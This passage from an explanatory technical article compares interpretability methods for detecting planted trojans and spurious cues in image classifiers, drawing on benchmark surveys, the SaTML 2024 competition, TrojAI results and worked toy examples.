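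With a CPPN, visualizing inner neurons worked less well than visualizing the target neuron, but with the Fourier form the two worked equally well on average. This may be partly because some runs of the off-the-shelf code for inner neurons failed. When all ten runs for a trojan failed, participants saw a plain grey image.

### How certain is the ranking?

The share of correct answers in one cell has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, since

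$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}} = 0.05$$

where $p$ is the probability that a participant answers correctly. That covers only the choice of participants, though. The choice of trojans adds much more uncertainty. RFLA-Perturb, for example, beats RFLA-Gen by 6 points on average, but the difference ranges from 97 points in its favour (98% against 1% on the fork) to 59 points against it (10% against 69% on the strawberry). With a spread like that over 12 trojans, the standard error of the average difference is about 13 points. Another dozen triggers could easily reverse the order of the two methods. The weakness of the Fourier methods is better established, because they failed on nearly everything.

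Casper and colleagues conclude from the unpredictable pattern that users should combine tools rather than look for one best method. The combination scored highest, but its lead of about 1 point over RFLA-Perturb is not statistically significant. For the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, people who saw all the methods' images together got only about 70% right, while choosing the best method for each trojan would give an average of 89%. The 89% is a little inflated because it uses the highest of nine scores, picked after the fact. For the donut, 86% chose correctly from RFLA-Gen's images alone, but only 45% did when those images were mixed with the rest. It might therefore work better to show people each method's images separately and collect several guesses, but the study did not test this.

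### Problems with a forced choice

Casper and colleagues warn that a multiple-choice test can make a useless image look successful. TABOR scored 45% on the jellybeans, although they say its images essentially looked like random noise. They suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options. TABOR also has the highest average on the style trojans, but this reflects the test format more than the quality of TABOR's images.

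Chance resemblance can lower scores as well as raise them. TABOR's scores run from 1% on the fork to 47% on the strawberry, so people who see noise don't spread their answers evenly over the options. This makes 12.5% a poor baseline for any individual question. A better baseline would come from showing people images synthesised in the same way, for the same target class, from a reference model without the trojan. If 40% of people also chose "strawberry" for those images, a score of 47% for the trojaned network would be very weak evidence that the method had revealed the trigger. Casper and colleagues report no such control. Still, chance resemblance seems unlikely to explain scores above 90%, which at least one method achieved on five of the 12 trojans: the emoji, clownfish, fork, apple and sandwich.

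The survey is also easier than the engineer's task. Participants chose from eight options that they knew included the right answer, but the engineer would have to come up with "hospital tag" herself from ten strange pictures. SNAFUE's photographs should be easier to describe, but SNAFUE found only two of the four patch triggers even when its library contained them.

### Can a program replace the participants?

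Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tried CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP turns an image into a vector $u$ and each of the eight options into a vector $v_k$, then assigns option $k$ the confidence

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(u, v_k)\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{8}\exp\big(s\cos(u, v_m)\big)}$$

where $s$ is a constant. The researchers averaged the confidence in the correct option over the ten images. For methods that visualise inner neurons, where each image shows a different neuron, they used only the image about which CLIP was most confident.

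CLIP did poorly, with an average confidence in the right option of between 6% and 21% for each of the nine methods. For the fork, its average never exceeded 5%, although 98% of people recognised the fork in RFLA-Perturb's images. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because average confidence differs from accuracy. If CLIP gave the right option 30% and every other option 10%, it would always choose correctly but score only 30%. Casper and colleagues nevertheless recommend human trials until automated evaluation improves. CLIP dates from 2021, and current image-and-text models might well do better.

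### The 2024 competition

A public contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, then used the same network. Entrants had to submit ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers surveyed 100 people about them in the same way as before. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* set the goal of finding a new method that would help people identify the trojans at least 50% of the time. The previous best was 49%, achieved by all nine earlier methods combined.

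*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, a modified version of RFLA-Gen, set a new record above that 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

FEUD's developers report its score for each trojan in the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The 12 scores average 45%, which is below the old record, set by RFLA-Perturb in 2023. The other two entries ranked below FEUD, so only the winner improved on the earlier methods.

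**RFLA-Gen2**, the winning entry by Yun and colleagues, extends RFLA-Gen with a penalty on patches that resemble the target class and a way to choose among the generated patches. The selection relies on a side effect of planting a trojan. A network that learns to label forks as cicadas, for example, may also become more likely to confuse spatulas with cicadas, because spatulas look a bit like forks. Comparing the predictions of the trojaned network with those of a reference model can reveal such new confusions. For natural triggers, Yun and colleagues checked whether the network assigned a generated patch to one of the newly confused classes. They also trained the generator several times and kept the most effective patches.

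**FEUD** (feature embeddings using diffusion) works in three stages. It first optimises the pixels of a patch, much as the adversarial patch method does, with a penalty on similarity to the target class. Moore and Shriver, two of its developers, used five example images of the target class for this penalty. An image-to-text program then describes the patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model, which turns noisy or rough images into realistic ones, redraws the patch, guided by the description.

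Redrawing can make a vague pattern recognisable. With FEUD, 82% of people identified the smiley emoji, 92% the clownfish and 85% the fork. Its average for natural features was 63%, compared with 25% for the adversarial patch method in 2023, although the redrawing is not the only difference between the two methods. But the redrawing depends on the description. For the apple, the description was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and only 3% of people identified the trigger. For the jaguar style, whose target class is a breed of dog, the description was of a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The patch had apparently picked up the target class despite the penalty, so the diffusion model was prompted to draw a dog.

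Casper and colleagues call FEUD's pictures the most realistic of the four entries in their competition report. This realism could mislead a user, since a crisp picture of the wrong object is more convincing than a blurry one. Shriver says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision* that the main aim was to find patches, and that the work is still very experimental.

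**Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, takes almost the opposite approach, optimising the pixels of a whole image with very weak priors so the result reflects what the network has learned rather than what a generator can draw. A diversity term encourages the images to show different features of the class. The developers found that maximising the class score tended to bring out the strong natural features of the class and obscure the trojan, so they replaced the score with a cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The order of the three image-based entries fits the announcement's prediction that strong priors would help, since people had to recognise the triggers.

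**TextCAVs** does not synthesise images at all. It tests a list of named concepts and reports those to which the network is most sensitive. The method of Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, builds on TCAV but replaces the example images of each concept with its name. A small linear layer $h$ learns to translate CLIP's vectors into the activations of the network's penultimate layer. For a concept $c$ and a class $k$, the sensitivity is

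$$S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot h\big(\Psi(c)\big)$$

where $\Psi(c)$ is CLIP's vector for the name of the concept and $w_k$ holds the weights that connect the penultimate layer to class $k$. This score alone would mostly bring up legitimate concepts, such as "toad" for "bullfrog". For the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked concepts by how much higher they scored in the trojaned network than in a standard ImageNet network:

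$$\Delta_{c,k} = S^{\text{trojaned}}_{c,k} - S^{\text{reference}}_{c,k}$$

A language model generated the list of concepts by naming things similar to each ImageNet class, and participants saw the top five concepts for each target class. The list has to include the trigger or something close to it. TextCAVs also needs some images to train the layer $h$, but they don't have to contain the trigger.

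Nicolson and colleagues also tried the method on a medical cue. From a chest X-ray dataset, they removed every patient with a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on the rest could use the devices as a cue for collapsed lungs. The researchers then tested 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports. Of the 50 that scored highest for collapsed lung, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. Someone reading the first list would have a good chance of noticing the problem, even without the second. This worked because radiologists write about tubes and pacemakers. They have little reason to mention a hospital tag, so the engineer's cue would probably be missing from such a list unless she thought to add it.

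### Four secret trojans

The network also contained four natural-feature trojans that the organisers kept secret. For these, teams had no answer options and could make one guess per trojan, using any method. They were weaker than most of the other trojans, with success rates between 17.6% and 40.0%.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
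|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is stronger evidence than the surveys provide that these tools can lead people to a trigger they haven't seen. Four of the five entries identified even the chair, the weakest trojan.

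In some of its errors, SNAFUE seems to have returned something that the network associates with the target class for ordinary reasons. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag.

The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the trojaned network with a reference model. This should help with errors like these, because a normal network also associates boxing gloves with punching bags, so the comparison cancels out that association. The evidence that it helps is weak, though, since Prototype Generation and FEUD each missed only one trigger without a reference model. The competitors could also download a standard ImageNet network as their reference, whereas the engineer would have to train her own knee classifier on X-rays without the tag. If she used the hospital's data instead, her reference model might learn the same cue, and the comparison would hide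 it.

These results also come from specialists who knew that the trojans existed and that the triggers were natural objects, and who could practise on 12 known trojans in the same network. MIT CSAIL lists only successful entries, so there may have been other entries with no correct guesses.

### Detecting a trojan without recognising the trigger

The TrojAI programme, which ran from 2020, applied trigger reconstruction to far more networks. Its teams wrote software that estimated the probability that a given network contained a trojan. In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction, which they call *trigger inversion*, as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best detectors of this kind reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. One team's detectors reached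 only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so performance depends heavily on the method.

Even when a program can flag trojaned networks with an AUC of 0.9, the reconstructed triggers may be meaningless to a human. Reese and colleagues note that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features or combine them in an unrecognisable way, which was why FEUD was developed. The difference between detecting a trojan and identifying its trigger is especially clear with style triggers. FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal features as well as pixels, detected trojaned networks with 93% accuracy in tests that included style triggers, but people in the surveys could hardly identify such triggers at all.

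Some of the detectors also used resources that an ordinary user wouldn't have. TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers, favouring connected shapes, and passes their properties to a second network that classifies the model as trojaned or clean. That second network has to learn from a collection of models already known to be trojaned or clean, which the engineer, with only one model, doesn't have. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these training models. Reese and colleagues report that most teams later adapted their methods to work with less data.

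Legitimate features caused false alarms in TrojAI as well, and one method, Ex-Ray, deals with them without a reference model. When a reconstructed trigger makes the network classify images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal features that, when exchanged between real images of A and B, makes the network swap their labels. It then finds the features through which the trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is part of the normal difference between the classes. Adding this check to an existing detector, ABS, improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

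For a spurious cue, the result would presumably depend on the user's images. If her grade 2 knees all had the tag, it would count as part of the normal difference between grade 2 and the other grades, and Ex-Ray would not flag it. The tag should stand out if she used images without it, so the lack of tagged X-rays would be an advantage here.

Reese and colleagues list several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes a small and consistent trigger, struggles when several triggers lead to the same class, and can take a lot of computing time. In one round for object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, the software was allowed 10 minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Time would be less of a problem for the engineer, who has only five grades to search. Methods are still changing. *DISTIL* (2025) needs no clean images and uses the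 classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model from pure noise onward, whereas FEUD uses diffusion only at the end.

All the survey results, including those from the competition, come from the same ResNet-50. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into small squares and learns which of them to relate to each other. TrojAI included some vision transformers in its September 2022 image round, which used street-sign classifiers with patch triggers. Trigger inversion had a reported AUC of 0.86 in that round, lower than the best results in the earlier rounds. The networks in that round also differed in their number of classes and types of sign, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the transformers.

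## How do the two families compare when the images already contain the cue?

If some of the engineer's own X-rays have the tag, that should help attribution maps more than synthesis, because a map can then mark the tag. Two teams have tested both kinds of tool on networks with planted flaws, and their results on attribution seem to conflict.

### Sixteen attribution methods on patch trojans

In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods from Captum, a public software library. Some use gradients, while others, such as occlusion and LIME, alter parts of the picture. They used only the patch trojans, because a pasted patch has an exact position. They ran every method on 100 pictures containing a trigger, for both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 (an older design) with the same patch trojans.

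The score was the Pearson correlation between the map and a mask that equals 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For a trigger that fills a share $p$ of the picture, this is

$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the map's average values inside and outside the trigger, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole map. The patches give $p \approx 0.08$.

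As a baseline, the researchers scored an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat it, though plain gradients, LIME and three other methods that alter the picture did modestly better on average.

That is a poor result for attribution, but the score is strict. A map that highlights one in ten of the trigger's pixels and nothing else would show a viewer where the trigger is, yet its correlation with the mask would be only about 0.30. Occlusion has an advantage because its sliding square produces solid blocks, like the trigger. Signs also affect the score, because the maps had values between −1 and 1, so positive and negative pixels inside the trigger partly cancel in $\mu_{\text{in}}$. Captum returns absolute values for plain gradients by default, which may be why they did better than the other gradient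 methods.

The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, used a different score, the average absolute difference between map and mask. By that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, so the comparison with the edge detector depends on the choice of score. But only occlusion frequently beat a completely blank map. Losing to a blank map sounds damning until one works out what it takes to win. For a map with values $s_i$ over $N$ pixels, the difference is

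$$p - \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{inside}} s_i - \sum_{\text{outside}} |s_i|\Big)$$

and a blank map scores $p$. A map therefore wins only if its net weight on the trigger exceeds all its weight elsewhere. A map with 40% of its weight on the trigger would lose, although that is about five times the trigger's share of the area.

### Caricatures and the anomaly score

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, gave attribution and synthesis the same pictures and the same score. Their four attribution methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (computed from the last convolutional layer) and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. For synthesis they used *caricatures*. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations that picture $x$ produces in layer $\ell$, its caricature is

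$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'}\; \big\langle f_\ell(x'),\, f_\ell(x) \big\rangle$$

with some constraints to keep the result readable. The search looks for a new picture that pushes the layer as far as possible in the direction in which the original picture pushed it, so the result exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the original. A caricature thus starts from a picture the user supplies, whereas the methods in the 2023 survey start from a target class.

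The researchers trained 12 reference models, all ResNet-50s that differ only in their random seed. Let $z$ be the map or caricature of a picture for the network under test, and $z_1, \ldots, z_{12}$ the same for the reference models. The *anomaly score* is

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to } z_1, \ldots, z_{12}}{\text{average distance between two of } z_1, \ldots, z_{12}}$$

The distance is LPIPS, which uses the activations of another image network and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. A score well above 1 means the network under test differs from the reference models more than they differ from each other. The CCM figures in the 2022 study lacked this baseline.

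### Detecting a flawed model from ordinary pictures

Denain and Steinhardt tested 24 flawed networks. Ten had flaws that usually lower accuracy noticeably, and nearly every method detected these. The other 14 are closer to the engineer's problem. Six had trojans. Four had learned a spurious cue, the number of the correct class printed in the bottom-right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training pictures. Three were trained without one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces.

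For the detection test, the researchers averaged the anomaly score over 50 ordinary ImageNet pictures. A method detected a network if the average was higher than that of every reference model. The numbers of networks detected were:

| Method | Trojans (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
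| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither family does better overall. Caricatures detected all the trojans but only one of the four networks with a spurious cue. Integrated gradients showed almost the reverse pattern, detecting all four spurious cues. Both results largely held when Denain and Steinhardt changed the network used to compute the distance measure. Caricatures then detected five or six of the trojans, and integrated gradients still detected all four spurious cues. Guided backpropagation's results on trojans were much less stable, ranging from one to five detected.

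A single detection is weak evidence that a method works. Integrated gradients could have detected its one trojan by luck, because a thirteenth sound network would have about a one in 13 chance of scoring higher than the other 12. The one spurious cue that caricatures detected was probably in the network trained on pictures that all contained a number. That network does badly on ordinary pictures, so its low accuracy would have revealed the problem without caricatures.

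The four detections by integrated gradients are surprising after the 2022 study, because these 50 pictures did not contain the cue. They agree with Cardozo and colleagues' finding on toy images that learning a cue changes the maps of pictures without it. Here too, a program found the change by comparing the network with several sound ones, and nobody tested whether a person could see it.

### Recognising the pictures that set off the flaw

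The second test used pictures with the trigger or cue. Denain and Steinhardt computed the anomaly score for 40 ordinary pictures and 40 on which the flawed network behaves unusually. They then measured how well the score separates the two groups, using the AUC expressed as a percentage. With so few pictures, an AUC between 40% and 60% could be chance.

| Method | Six trojans | Number on 10% of training pictures | 30% | 50% | 100% |
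|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100 | 72 | 77 | 80 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients | 94–99 | 82 | 77 | 85 | 42 |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100 | 51 | 70 | 64 | 57 |
| Caricatures, six earlier layers | 37–80 | 42–57 | 43–55 | 40–57 | 39–77 |
| Caricatures, latest layer | 69–93 | 55 | 51 | 52 | 64 |

All four attribution methods identified the triggered pictures almost perfectly, while most caricatures did not. Integrated gradients identified them even for the five trojaned networks it had failed to detect from ordinary pictures. A trojaned network may process ordinary pictures normally, so detecting the network from those pictures is a different task from identifying triggered ones.

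The near-perfect figures need careful interpretation, though, because each map explains the class its own network predicts. When a picture contains the trigger, the trojaned network predicts the target class and the reference models predict what is in the picture, so their maps explain different classes. Someone with 12 reference models could find these pictures just by comparing the predictions. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) also lists the choice of which prediction to explain among the factors that can make such evaluations unreliable.

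The results for the printed numbers fit this account. If the number on a test picture is the right one, the flawed network and the reference models should mostly agree on the class, and the attribution scores for these flawed networks are much lower. The drop puzzled Denain and Steinhardt, because a method that highlights regions should highlight a number in the corner as easily as a trigger.

But the change of class can't be the whole explanation. A network that has never seen the class "backpack" doesn't predict it for pictures of backpacks either, so its maps also explain a different class from the reference models' maps. Yet attribution scored only 46% to 59% on those pictures. Presumably the network predicts a similar object and its maps still mark the bag. With a trojan, the evidence for the new class is elsewhere in the picture, and the maps apparently shift there.

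Denain and Steinhardt were also surprised that integrated gradients did worst, at 42%, for the network trained with a number in every picture. Ordinary pictures have no number, so they probably made this network behave abnormally too. If so, the test had no normal pictures to compare with.

The researchers meant both tests to be easy, so a method's failure is more informative than its success. For half of their trojans, they poisoned 30% to 50% of the training images, compared with one in 3,000 for each patch trojan in the 2023 benchmark.

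### Why the results for trojans seem to conflict

Denain and Steinhardt find that attribution maps can be used to detect trojaned pictures almost perfectly, while Casper and colleagues find that most attribution methods can't consistently beat an edge detector on such pictures. Both results can be true because the papers score the maps differently. Denain and Steinhardt measure whether a map changes more than it would in a sound network, and Casper and colleagues measure whether it lies on the trigger. A map that moves to the wrong place would pass only the first test.

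In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) show such a case. Their trojaned network classifies any picture with a yellow square as "tench", a fish. The attribution map for an ordinary picture of a harvester marks the harvester, but when the square is added, the map marks the hay.

Their study also allows a more direct check on the effect of the score, because they scored the same maps in two ways. They planted trojans in 36 networks and drew a box around the region each map marked. One score was the overlap between this box and a box around the trigger, divided by the area the two boxes cover together. The other, the *recovering rate*, was how often the network returned to the correct class when they replaced the marked region with the original pixels.

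The two scores often disagree. For a ResNet-50 with a 20×20 square in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16, the lowest of the seven methods, and a recovering rate of 100%, the highest. A box that contains the whole trigger and has that overlap is about six times as large as the trigger but still covers only 5% or so of the picture. By one score this is a failure, and by the other it is perfect. (The recovering rate is too generous in its own way, since a box around the entire picture would do very well.)

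Denain and Steinhardt suggest that the 2020 study's more sophisticated trojans are another reason most methods did badly in it. That can't account for much, because half of the networks had plain grey squares as triggers. The poor results owe more to the strict standard Lin and colleagues used, since they concluded that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the trigger *completely*.

The trigger does matter, however. When Lin and colleagues placed grey squares at random positions in images given to a ResNet-50, occlusion's overlap fell from 0.68 for a 20×20 square to 0.20 for 40×40 and 0.11 for 60×60, while Guided Grad-CAM's rose from 0.51 to 0.65. So whether larger triggers are easier or harder to find depends on the attribution method.

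Occlusion was the best method in the 2023 benchmark but the worst of seven, by both scores, on Lin and colleagues' 60×60 squares, where its recovering rate was only 15%. The benchmark used the same type of network and randomly placed 64×64 patches. Casper and colleagues don't discuss this conflict because, to their knowledge, no earlier evaluation on a debugging task had included occlusion. They do warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features.

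Part of the conflict may come from how Lin and colleagues drew their boxes. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, repeated the test with three changes. They used absolute values for all gradient methods, replaced the fixed brightness threshold with a fixed number of pixels equal to the trigger's size, and compared the pixels instead of boxes around them. On two datasets of small images, LIME went from last or joint last to first, with average ranks of 1.00 and 1.25, and occlusion came second. This reordering required no change to the networks, and none to the maps except in the treatment of signs. It agrees with the benchmark's finding that occlusion does well, though these networks and images were much smaller. Fixing the number of pixels also suits methods that mark solid blocks.

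Zhou and colleagues showed experimentally that strict scoring isn't the only reason attribution did badly. They assigned labels to bird photographs at random, then added a cue, such as a watermark or a blur around the edge, to every picture with one of the two labels. Nothing else predicts the label, so a network that scores above 95% must be using the cue. It is less certain that the networks in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues relied on their cue, the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same bird-or-dog data could be accurate on the animals alone as well as on the backgrounds alone.

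They scored each map by the share of its total weight that fell in the region $C$ where the cue could appear:

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

This score takes absolute values, so signs can't cancel, and it doesn't penalise a map for marking only a few pixels of the cue. The score should be close to 100%. SHAP, the best of five methods, averaged 69% for a region that covered 40% of the picture, where an evenly weighted map would score 40%. Nearly a third of SHAP's weight therefore lay on pixels that carried no information about the label.

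Making the cue more visible didn't reliably help, except with SHAP on watermarks. The maps also often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so an engineer who looked at a map for an untagged X-ray could be misled about why the network had *not* chosen the target class.

So the choice of score explains much of the apparent conflict, but some of the maps' errors are real. It is harder to say how much the triggers contributed, because none of these papers scores the same maps both ways on one of Denain and Steinhardt's trojans.

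### Did the benchmark compare the two families?

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools on the same task. But the two halves of their benchmark had little in common beyond the patch trojans and the ResNet-50:

| | Attribution | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures supplied | All contained the trigger | None had to contain it |
| Trojans | Patches only | Patches, styles and natural features |
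| Networks | ResNet-50 and VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
| Score | Correlation with the trigger's position | Share of people who chose the right trigger |
| Baseline | Edge detector | Guessing among eight options |

A correlation of 0.2 and a survey result of 47% have no common scale, and neither measure would work for the other family. The correlation can't be computed for a synthesised picture of a smiley emoji, because the picture has no position in any photograph. If people took the survey with ten trojaned photographs and their attribution maps, most would probably choose the smiley emoji even if every map were blank, because the emoji is in all ten.

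The survey can also be unfair to synthesis. Ya and colleagues searched for other patterns that set off a trojan and found many that were far from the planted trigger's position but had an even better loss on the network. A tool that returns such a pattern has found a real weakness, but people won't recognise the planted trigger in it. The same finding undermines the pixel score, since the network may have learned only part of the trigger, and a map that marks only that part is correct.

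The benchmark shows that synthesis can sometimes help people find a trigger they have no pictures of, which attribution maps can't do. It doesn't show that synthesis is still more useful when people have pictures with the trigger.

Denain and Steinhardt come closer to a fair comparison, since they tested both families on the same networks and pictures and used the same score. But their score measures whether a program rates a picture as unusual, not whether a person can identify the cue. They also leave out synthesis methods that don't start from a picture, the kind the survey tested.

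### What a matched test would hold fixed

In a matched test, people would answer the same question about the same networks with each tool. One could then measure how much a tool adds to what they would have noticed anyway:

$$G = \big(p^{\text{flawed}}_{\text{tool}} - p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{tool}}\big) - \big(p^{\text{flawed}}_{\text{none}} - p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{none}}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who name the planted cue. It is measured for a flawed network and for a reference model, each with the tool and with only the pictures and the network's predictions. Comparing with the reference model corrects for maps that mark a tag the network ignores, and for noise that happens to look like a strawberry. Comparing with the group that has no tool corrects for the fact that people can see the cue in the pictures.

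All participants would need the same set of images, with the cue in a known share of them and no labels to show which. That share should vary, because people may notice the cue without any tool if every image has it, and attribution has nothing to mark if none does. Between those extremes, for example with 30 tagged X-rays among the engineer's 1,656, it is unclear whether she would get further with pooled maps or with synthesised images. The test would also have to tell either all participants the target class or none of them, because the synthesis methods in the benchmark were given it, and searching 1,000 classes is much more work than searching one. Participants should have equal time and describe the cue in their own words.

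The engineer could run a small version herself. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a network that is certain to use a known feature and try their inspection tools on it before they inspect the real network. She could paste a marker onto some of her knee X-rays, train a network on them, and give a colleague who doesn't know about the marker an hour with each tool. The result would apply only to markers like the one she chose.

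## Why do the two families succeed and fail in different cases?

An attribution map describes how a model responds at one image, or along a path to it from a baseline. Feature synthesis searches for the image that produces the largest response. A cue can dominate the map and be invisible in the synthesized image, or the reverse, and a classifier small enough to work out by hand can show how this happens.

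### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose a network reduces every X-ray to two numbers, neither below zero: $o$, the evidence of arthritis in the joint (the object), and $t$, the evidence of a hospital tag. Its score for the target class is

$$f(o,t) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(o) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The tag counts for nothing until $t$ passes 1.

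Take an untagged X-ray with $o=3$ and $t=0$. The score is 6. The gradient is 2 for the object and 0 for the tag, because a tiny increase in $t$ changes nothing. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the object 6 and the tag 0. Both maps are right about this image, since its whole score comes from the joint. They are also exactly the maps of a sound model with the score $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(o)$, so the engineer can't detect the flaw from them however carefully she looks. (Real networks are less tidy: Cardozo and colleagues' classifier did find traces of a cue in cue-free maps.)

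With a tag at $t=3$, the score rises to 16. Integrated gradients still gives the object 6, and the tag now gets

$$3\int_0^1 5\cdot \mathbf{1}[3\alpha > 1]\,d\alpha = 3\cdot 5\cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 10$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Synthesis needs a limit, because otherwise the score can grow without bound. Suppose $o+t=6$, as if a picture had room for only a fixed amount of evidence. A picture that is all tag scores 25 and one that is all object scores 12, so the highest-scoring picture shows the tag, even though nobody supplied an image with one.

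If the tag's weight drops from 5 to 1, the object gives the higher score, 12 to 5, and synthesis returns an ordinary picture of arthritis. The tag still affects the scores of tagged X-rays, though. At $o=t=3$ the score is 8, and integrated gradients attributes 2 of those points to the tag. Attribution therefore has the advantage for a weak cue, provided that the engineer has a tagged image.

Prototype Generation ran into this problem in the 2024 competition, when strong natural features of a class obscured the trojans. Subtracting the score of a sound reference model, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(o)$, can help because it leaves only the tag term. The best picture then contains only the tag, whatever the weight.

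Even with the original weight of 5, synthesis can miss the tag, because gradient ascent moves in small steps. Along the line $o+t=6$, each unit moved from object to tag changes the score by $-2$ while $t$ is below 1 and by $+3$ above it. A search that starts at $t=0$ therefore stays there, with a score of 12. Random restarts solve this here, since five starting points in six lie above $t=1$ and lead to the tag. They would help less if the tag term were $30\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-5.5)$. The best picture would still be all tag, with a score of 15, but only one starting point in 12 would lead to it, and ten restarts would all miss it 42% of the time.

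Whether the user finds the tag also depends on which results they keep. With a tag weight of 2.2, most starts still end at the tag, but the score there is 11, just below the object's 12, so a user who keeps only the highest-scoring result discards the tag. Casper and colleagues kept the 10 best of 100 runs for each method and trojan, so they may have discarded some recognisable triggers. With a weight of 1, restarts don't help, because every step towards the tag lowers the score.

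### How likely is the cue to be in the images?

For attribution, the first requirement is that the engineer looks at an image with the cue. If a share $p$ of the images contain it and she inspects $n$ maps of randomly chosen ones, the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose she had the poisoned training set of the 2023 benchmark, in which one image in 3,000 carries a given patch. Fifty maps would give her a 1.7% chance of seeing the patch, and she would need almost 9,000 for a 95% chance. With her own clean images, she would never see it, because $p$ would be zero. For a cue in a fifth of the images, like the photographer's tag on the PASCAL horses, ten maps give an 89% chance and 14 give 95%.

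She can improve these odds by sampling images according to the model's predictions. With the fork trojan, for example, the network should label about ten of the 33 or so validation pictures that probably show a fork as "cicada". If it also recognises 40 of the 50 real cicadas, about one in five of the pictures it labels "cicada" will contain a fork, compared with one in 1,500 across the validation set, and ten maps are again enough. But she wouldn't need a map to see that a dinner table labelled "cicada" is wrong. The map would only help her decide whether the network responds to the fork, the plate or the food.

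Synthesis avoids this sampling problem. Whether it finds a cue depends on how strongly the network learned the cue, which is only loosely related to how often the cue appeared in training.

### Trojans and ordinary spurious correlations

The two central studies planted flaws that differ in these respects. The 2023 patch trojans are rare in training data, absent from clean test data and strong enough to change more than 90% of predictions. Adebayo and colleagues put their cue on every training image of one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as an extra feature that is linked to the target class because an attacker distorted the sample, and says this link does not exist in the true data distribution. An ordinary spurious correlation, however, often does exist in the data that people collect. If a hospital tags certain X-rays, the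 tag will be common in both its training and test images.

A planted trigger differs from a naturally occurring feature only in how it got into the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto ImageNet's cat pictures without changing any labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network towards "cat". They also showed that, with unmodified training data, inserting a tennis ball into a picture is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball". They conclude that detecting a trigger requires assumptions about the data or the attack.

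Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. They define $g_\phi(k)$ as a model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it, measured so that a higher value means a better fit to the label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:
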